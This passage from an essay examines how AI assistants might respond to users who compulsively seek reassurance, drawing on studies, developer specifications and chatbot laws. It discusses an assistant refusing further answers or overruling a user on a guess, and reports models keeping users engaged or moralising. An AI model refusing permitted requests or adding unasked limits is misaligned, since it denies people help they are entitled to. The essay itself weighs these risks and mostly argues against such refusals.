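The same model explains why we can't treat a refusal as endorsement. Suppose that in the morning Cara values making $x$ checks a night at $u(x) = 2x - x^2$, which is highest at one check, where it equals 1. At night she feels a temptation of $\gamma = 2$ per check, so she maximises $4x - x^2$ and makes two checks, which are worth 0 by her morning standard. A limit of one check a night would therefore be worth 1 unit to her.

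But whether she accepts it depends on what she expects to do:

| Temptation she expects, $\tilde\gamma$ | Checks she expects to make | What she thinks the limit is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

If she expects no temptation, she thinks she will stop at one anyway and sees no point in a limit. Laibson (2018) says in a lecture that such people "prefer freedom" and would never choose to bind themselves without some compensation. She would turn down the limit for what sounds like the same reason as someone who has no temptation at all. There is some evidence that people fail to foresee temptation. In the social media experiment, people without limits repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 4%, although the researchers had just reminded them of their past use.

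Cara may also refuse the limit because she knows that having no answer at eleven would frighten her, which is the reason she needs it. Others will refuse because they might have a real emergency, or because they don't want software to limit their use. Ben may refuse because he sees no point in a limit. The method detects temptation, so it can miss a habit that continues without much of it.

Accepting a limit is imperfect evidence too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people contracts that committed them to going to the gym more. Many accepted and attendance rose, but Carrera and colleagues found that some of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and from people valuing the contracts more or less at random. Allcott and colleagues reply that this is less likely to explain their results, because their participants kept limits for twelve weeks and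 those who set tighter ones also tended to report more signs of addiction. That seems right, so a user who keeps a limit for weeks gives better evidence than one who accepts it once.

What people do when they reach the limit is also informative, but ambiguous. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a short delay before an override can separate a real need from a passing temptation, because the temptation may fade while the person waits. This might work for Finn when he sees the icon and wants another score, but it might not for Cara, whose fear could grow during the wait. She could also easily switch to another chatbot. People spent about half of the time they saved through the limits on other apps on their phones.

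### Two weeks without an assistant

A pause shows more than a limit does because it reveals how people live without the thing they keep returning to. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a pause with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

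Loneliness fell slightly more in the fourteen-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. These participants also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported. Their emotional state, wider wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly compared with the other group.

When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the fourteen-day group reported little or no difference, and about as many reported an improvement. Some had looked for more company or stayed longer in conversations. About 8% said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an assistant, such as asking family members for recipes. Others mentioned more free time or less distraction.

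Most people seem to have returned to their earlier level of AI use. Two weeks after the pause, the fourteen-day group reported less AI use than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Either participants overestimated how much they had changed, or the change was too small and variable to detect in the records. Loneliness was still lower in the fourteen-day group.

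These people may still have endorsed their use of ChatGPT. Someone might know that she is a little lonelier because she no longer asks colleagues for help, and still prefer to get her work done faster. People knowingly make a similar tradeoff when they move to another city for a job. The result might give her a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't show what she would decide. Going back to ChatGPT doesn't prove endorsement either, since habit and compulsion would also bring people back once the payments stopped.

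We also learn very little from the trial about people like Cara. If 2% of users are compulsive, the fourteen-day group probably included about six of them. There may have been fewer, because everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who couldn't bear to would have stayed away. So would some who depend on it for good reasons. Despite an $80 bonus for completing the fourteen days without AI, about a fifth of the people in that group who finished the study broke the rules at least once. The researchers don't report why, and a lapse could be due to a deadline as easily as an urge.

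People with older ChatGPT accounts showed a larger fall in loneliness, but people who spent more time using ChatGPT each day did not. A provider that offered pauses based on daily use would not have found the people who gained most.

### What Ana, Ben and Cara would do

For the three email checkers, the most useful pause would stop only the nightly check and leave the assistant's other functions available. Changing the setting is a different test, because the assistant stays available and only the surroundings change. If the view of habit that Wood, Mazar and Neal defend in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (2021) is right, a new setting should disrupt Ben more than the other two.

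| | Two weeks without the check | A month in a new place, with the check available |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Misses the lessons and looks for another way to study | Arranges a new time for them |
| Ben | Reaches for the assistant on the first few nights, then thinks little of it | Asks much less, perhaps without noticing |
| Cara | Feels worse at first and may seek reassurance elsewhere | Asks whenever the fear comes |

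A pause could also give Cara information she can't get while she is constantly checking. If she sends her emails unchecked for fourteen evenings and her manager is as friendly as before, she has some evidence that the checks weren't protecting her. Her opinion would then be better informed than it was before the pause, which is one of the conditions for endorsement.

Distress during a pause is easy to misread. Suppose Ana has a job interview in English on the second Friday. Losing her lessons that week would upset her badly, and she might break the pause. Cara might break it on the same night and score the same on a distress scale, although Ana has lost something she values and Cara has lost her way of escaping a fear.

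The assistant can learn more from what would relieve the distress than from how strong it is. Ana would need another way to learn, such as a human tutor, while Cara would need only something calming. Cara's distress might also fade over the two weeks as nothing bad happens, while Ana's would last until she had another way to prepare. Once calm, Ana would want the lessons back, whereas Cara might be glad to have gone a week without checking. None of these signs is certain, since Cara's fear could just as well last the whole two weeks.

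A lack of distress is ambiguous too. Ben might feel nothing because the checks had become worthless to him, but people can also skip a sensible precaution, such as a weekly backup, without feeling anything.

### A test that combines the methods

These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. An assistant with memory could do this in three steps, if the user agreed.

The assistant would raise the subject at a calm time, perhaps the next morning, rather than straight after a request. It would first describe the pattern: "On thirty evenings last month you asked me, usually twice, about emails you'd already sent." Then it would ask whether the user would want to continue this way if the same need came up next month, and what, if anything, they would change. It would accept "I don't know" as an answer.

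Next, the assistant would offer a two-week limit that the user designs. Cara might choose to get one answer per email and wait ten minutes before asking for a second. The assistant would offer "no change" just as prominently, and it would not treat a refusal as an answer to the first question. A user could also choose to pause that kind of request entirely.

After two weeks, at another calm time, the assistant would report what happened, including how often the user overrode the limit. It would ask whether they had missed the extra answers, whether anything had gone wrong without them, and whether they wanted to keep the limit, change it or drop it. If the user had refused the limit, the assistant would only repeat the original question, to see whether their answer had changed.

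Each reading of the user's behaviour should be open to refutation:

| Reading | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The user endorses the requests | A calm, informed wish to stop on both occasions, with a reason other than shame; relief at having had the limit |
| The user does not endorse them | Calm approval on both occasions from someone who knows the pattern and its costs; a return to the requests for a purpose they can name |
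| The requests are habitual | Requests that continue unchanged without the usual cue, or that stop as soon as the user learns the answers are faulty |
| The requests are compulsive | Keeping the limit easily, with no urge to override it or to ask elsewhere; requests that end once the need is met |

A user can fit only one of the four readings, or one of the first two and one of the last two. If Ben has no view in either conversation and hardly notices the limit, his requests are probably habitual, and he neither endorses nor rejects them.

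Invented numbers can illustrate how much these steps might add. The earlier flag picked out 160 compulsive users and 980 others. Suppose compulsive users are five times as likely as the others to say calmly that they want to stop. Among people who say so, the odds of compulsion rise from 160:980 to 800:980, a probability of about 45%. If compulsive users are also four times as likely to keep a limit while often overriding it, the probability among people who do both is about 77%. As with the signs in usage records, the gain would be smaller if the two tend to occur together. For example, a person who dislikes wasting time might both say she wants to stop and struggle with a limit, without being compulsive.

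The test would still misclassify some people. Hassan asks every night whether his headache is a tumour. He would approve of these requests when asked at breakfast, refuse the limit, and approve again two weeks later. He would pass as someone who endorses his requests, unless the assistant also told him how small the risk was and he understood this.

All of this requires the user's consent, given while calm. Before the first question, the assistant should say that it would like to look back over earlier requests, explain what it would record and who could see the results, and make clear that saying no will not affect the help it gives. Agreeing to the question shouldn't commit the user to the limit, which they should be able to end at any time. Allcott and colleagues let participants opt out of the limits for good, and only about 4% did. A provider should not secretly withhold answers or make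 them worse to see whether Cara keeps asking, even though outcome devaluation experiments with rats work in roughly that way. The results may amount to a guess about her mental health, so she should be able to read, correct and delete them.

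## What should an assistant do when it cannot be sure?

Most users will never take part in a two-week test, and the assistant still has to answer Cara when she asks about the same email at 11:10 tonight. It may have a weak flag to help it judge, or only the conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards relevant to what it should do.

### What developers have committed to

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel a compulsion.

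This is close to the working test of endorsement given earlier, and just as hard to apply, because the assistant rarely hears the person's calm verdict. Askell and Carlsmith make it easier by treating reliance as acceptable unless there is some reason to think otherwise. One such reason is that the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. Ana has said this, so the assistant should explain its corrections to her instead of just returning a better email. Another is that Claude can "reasonably infer" that dependence isn't in the person's interest. Two questions about one email are weak evidence of this in Cara's case. If she typed "I hate that I keep doing this", the evidence would be much stronger.

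Askell and Carlsmith also worry about the opposite mistake, which includes needless warnings, moralising and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions. They suggest imagining how a response would look to two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy ones. The first might write about an assistant that reassured Cara every night, and the second about one that lectured Ana about overuse.

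OpenAI's closest commitment concerns what it trains its models to do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Taken literally, this requires OpenAI to tell beneficial time from non-beneficial time, which it can't do from session lengths. But it can partly keep the commitment without identifying anyone like Cara, by not rewarding its models for longer sessions.

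In individual conversations, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows an assistant to push back politely when a request seems to run counter to the user's best interests, but the assistant must then respect the user's final decision. In a sample exchange about reassurance, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved answer begins "Absolutely!" That is a good answer for someone who asks once, but the example includes no history, so it gives no guidance on a fifth request. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

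The *Model Spec* passages described here date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The listed changes mainly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do, and none affects these commitments. Both companies describe their documents as targets that their models don't always meet.

### Break reminders

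OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced reminders that appear during long sessions. The sample message says the user has been chatting for a while and asks if this is a good time for a break, with buttons labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Cara could press "This was helpful" and still return ten minutes later.

Some laws now require reminders too, but mostly for companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve American states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares states' requirements to remind users that they are talking to an AI, which is different from suggesting a break. Most of those states require the reminder every three hours,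 in some cases only for minors.

A few laws deal with breaks. In California, operators must remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Oregon will require this from January 2027, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, while Washington will only forbid operators to discourage breaks. China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026), cover adults as well. Just Security reports that providers there must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and must build in warnings about overdependence.

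An assistant that checks work emails probably falls outside all of these laws. Most of the state laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, according to MultiState, and Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* lists productivity tools among the exemptions in California and New York. China Daily describes China's rules as applying to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction.

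Even if the laws did apply, a timer would be a poor way to detect Cara's checking. At three minutes a night, she spends about 90 minutes a month on it, less than the single session that triggers a reminder in China. A programmer who spends the afternoon fixing a bug would see the reminder, and so would the patient who spent ten to twelve hours planning a business trip with chatbots. Reminders based on duration can reach some compulsive users, but they miss the short, repeated visits typical of reassurance seeking.

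It is also unclear how such a timer should treat someone who leaves and comes back. Davis Polk's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins. A better trigger for Cara would be a return to the same question with nothing new to add. Washington's rule against discouraging breaks has the advantage that an operator can follow it without knowing anything about the user.

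### When is it worth intervening?

An assistant that can't be sure has to weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let $p$ be the probability that a user's requests are compulsive, $I$ the cost of intervening when they aren't, and $H$ the cost of complying when they are. The average cost of intervening is $(1-p)I$, and the average cost of complying is $pH$. Intervening is therefore better when

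$$p > \frac{I}{I + H}$$

The flag described earlier was right about 14% of the time. At $p = 0.14$, intervening does more good than harm on average only if $H$ is more than about six times $I$ ($0.86/0.14 \approx 6.1$). Cara has to gain more than six people like Ana lose in total.

This assumes that intervening prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, complying has to be about twelve times as bad to justify intervening. Some compulsive users, like Dan, may also endorse what they are doing, so the share of flagged users who would welcome help is probably below 14%.

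The threshold also depends on what the assistant does. The drawbacks and benefits in this table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary. Here, the harm prevented replaces $H$.

| Response | Cost to a user like Ana | Harm prevented for a user like Cara | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the repetition once | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Offer a limit that the user sets | 2 | 15 | 12% |
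| Decline to answer again | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Declining prevents the most harm, but it requires by far the most certainty because it takes away something Ana values. At 14%, mentioning the repetition gains an average of 0.54 units per flagged user and offering a limit gains 0.38, while declining loses 14.4.

When the probability of compulsion is above the threshold for a response, that response is better than doing nothing, but another may be better still. In the earlier example of the combined test, some users had a 77% probability of compulsion. That is well above the threshold for declining, but offering a limit would still be slightly better, with an average gain of 11.1 units compared with 10.8 for declining.

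The burden on Ana also grows with repetition, from 1 unit if the assistant mentions the pattern once to 30 if it does so every night for a month. An assistant with memory should record that she has already answered and not raise the pattern again.

### Answering without feeding the worry

Answering as usual gives Ana her lesson, Ben a reply he hardly reads and Cara ten minutes of relief. But some ways of answering are better than others. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) tested how four models respond to people seeking reassurance. Wang drew 360 prompts from Reddit posts about fears such as falling ill, making a wrong decision or being rejected. Each model replied once to each prompt, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 found four of the behaviours Wang was looking for.

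| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing too much certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Telling the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Keeping the user engaged | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Naming the pattern of reassurance seeking or checking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

Qwen and Gemma tended to settle the question and stop. GPT-5.4 and Claude were more cautious but often invited the user to continue. In one example, GPT-5.4 told a user who feared the nerve disease ALS that reassurance helps only for a moment, then offered to go through the user's symptoms.

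The figures for certainty probably overstate the problem. For example, one user asked whether thinking about ALS could cause it, and GPT-5.4 correctly said no, but that answer counted as too certain. GPT-5.4 also scored the replies, including some of its own. Three people checked its selection of Reddit posts on a sample of 100, but nobody checked its scoring in the same way. The test also stopped after one reply, so it can't show whether any of these behaviours led people to ask again.

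Still, the results suggest a change that doesn't require guessing who is compulsive. When Cara asks if her email sounds rude, the assistant can say that it sounds polite, add that it can't know how her manager will take it, and stop there. It shouldn't offer an even softer version, since that would give her something new to regret. Ana loses little, because she can ask for another version if she wants one. OpenAI says it made a similar change in March 2026, when it updated a different model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…".

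### Mentioning the repetition

If Cara asks again, the assistant could answer and add, "You asked about this email ten minutes ago, and the text hasn't changed." It should compare the two texts first, because the remark would be false for Ana, whose second request each night is about a version she has just rewritten.

There is some evidence that describing people's behaviour to them can change it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) asked 704 adults in Britain to practise fractions and then take a test without help. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. After each exercise, some of them saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding next time. The message didn't tell them how much help to ask for.

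These messages roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer (odds ratio 0.47), and the people who saw them did better on the test. In an exploratory analysis, people who had requested the full answer to one exercise did so again on the next 69.7% of the time without the messages and 55.9% with them. But about as many people requested at least one full answer with the messages as without them, so the messages seem to have interrupted runs of requests more than they prevented the first one.

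The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.22 to 1.00. A result about fractions also may not apply to requests driven by fear. I expect a mention to help Ben more than Cara, because he may never have noticed his routine, whereas she knows about hers and wishes it would stop. She might even take the remark as a sign that she has annoyed the assistant. The assistant could add that asking again is fine but the answer hasn't changed.

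### Pointing back, and asking why

The assistant could also point to its earlier answer instead of writing a new one: "My answer from eleven still applies. The email is polite." This gives Cara no second wording to compare with the first. It also works for someone who has simply forgotten the answer. The assistant should first check that the earlier answer was right, so that it doesn't repeat a mistake with more authority. Neither Wang nor Maier and colleagues tested this response, so the argument for it is based on how reassurance seeking works and on the fact that the response has little downside.

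The assistant could also ask about the purpose of the request: "Would you like to change something in the email, or are you worried about how it came across?" Ana would say she wants to improve it. Ben might not have an answer. Cara could say that she is worried, even at eleven o'clock, because the question is about what she needs now and doesn't require her to judge her habits calmly. The assistant could then help her wind down instead of assessing the email again.

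Questions also have drawbacks. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. In Wang's scoring, a follow-up question can also count as keeping the user engaged. One question after a complete answer seems reasonable, but a series of questions about why Cara is worried could easily lead to an hour of analysis.

### Limits and refusals

The combined test described earlier should include a limit, and it matters that the user sets it. Maier and colleagues also gave some participants fewer points for correct answers if they had asked for more help. They used the assistant less overall, but their requests for full answers did not fall significantly. A penalty chosen by the designer may therefore discourage useful requests too.

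The assistant could also decline to reassure Cara a third time while still offering help. It might say, "I've answered this twice and nothing has changed, so I won't check it again tonight. I can help you plan tomorrow or take your mind off it." Unless it is following an instruction Cara gave in the morning, the assistant is overruling her based on a guess.

Refusing may also strengthen Cara's urge to ask, and she can open another chatbot in seconds. Maier and colleagues cite similar problems in education, where withholding answers can demotivate weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and students find ways around the restrictions. Ana would lose a lesson for no reason if the assistant refused.

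Declining therefore makes sense mainly when the user has asked for it in advance and nothing has changed since the last answer. If Grace pastes in a new reply from her manager, or Hassan's headache suddenly gets much worse, the assistant should treat the request as new. When it does decline, it should say so. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is doing its best, so it shouldn't quietly give Cara shorter and vaguer replies until she loses interest.

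### Is this paternalism?

A good argument against refusing Cara's request just because it was flagged is that she is an adult who asked a harmless question, and software shouldn't decide what she really wants. The argument is much weaker against telling her that the email hasn't changed, since she still decides what to do. It hardly applies to holding her to a limit she chose when she was calm, because that respects her own decision.

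Dan is a harder case because he knows that he loses an hour's sleep to his checking and still approves of it. The assistant might tell him once that an hour is a lot, but if he still wants the checks, it should provide them. The *Model Spec* seems right to combine pushing back with respect for the user's final decision. The drawback is that the assistant will keep helping some people do things that aren't good for them.

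### People whose needs look like symptoms

A flag will be wrong more often for some people than for others. Someone with a memory impairment may ask the same question five times because they have forgotten the answer. A user with dyslexia may want every email checked twice, and an autistic user may want a colleague's tone explained explicitly. All of them could fully endorse these requests and still show the signs that suggest compulsion.

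Suppose the flag wrongly picks out 50% of the non-compulsive users in such a group, instead of 10%. If 2% of the group are compulsive and the flag catches 80% of them, only about 3% of the users it picks out will be compulsive. To justify intervening, the harm of complying would have to be about thirty times the harm of intervening. Intervening may also do more harm in this group, because people who have often had to justify needing help are likely to resent having to justify it to an assistant.

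An assistant can also misjudge anxious users, who may have a good reason to ask. One of Wang's prompts came from someone leaving a ten-year relationship who wanted to hear that it wasn't a mistake. Claude replied that this need for external validation might be part of what the person had to work on. Wang's scoring treats this reply as good practice, but wanting reassurance about such a decision is ordinary, and a single message is weak evidence of a pattern. All 360 prompts came from posts already classified as reassurance seeking, so the test can't show how often the models would reply this way to Ana.

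The assistant can avoid much of this harm by describing only what happened. "You asked this ten minutes ago" is true of both Cara and someone who has forgotten, and it doesn't imply a diagnosis. Users should also be able to say "I need these repeated" once and have the assistant remember it.

### Who is watching, and who profits?

A provider can only notice that Cara repeats herself across many chats by analysing private conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI already uses automated systems to look for violations of its usage policies. It may refer cases to law enforcement after human review if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A user who knows this may reasonably worry about what else the company could do with a record suggesting that she is compulsive.

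The milder responses mostly don't require a profile of the user, because the assistant can see a repeated question in the current chat. For patterns across chats, it could use memory that the user has switched on and can delete. The comparison could also run on the user's own device, as it did in the study of ChatGPT users who shared only summary figures with researchers. With these restrictions, the assistant would not notice Cara's repeated requests when she starts a new chat with memory off. I think that is acceptable, given how often the flag is wrong.

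Providers also have a financial reason to let repetition continue. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about time spent. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness, and it hopes satisfied users will subscribe. By that measure, helping Cara stop her nightly visits would look like a loss. Wang found that GPT-5.4 and Claude often kept the conversation open, but this doesn't show that either company intended it, and many users like a helpful follow-up.

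Commercial interest could distort an intervention as well as prevent one. A provider might respond to Cara's worry by offering a soothing nightly conversation, which would keep her on the product longer. To guard against this, the provider could report whether people who receive an intervention go on to ask less about the same fear, and let outside researchers check the results. A limit that Cara sets herself also helps, because she decides how many answers she gets, even if the provider might gain from giving her a third.
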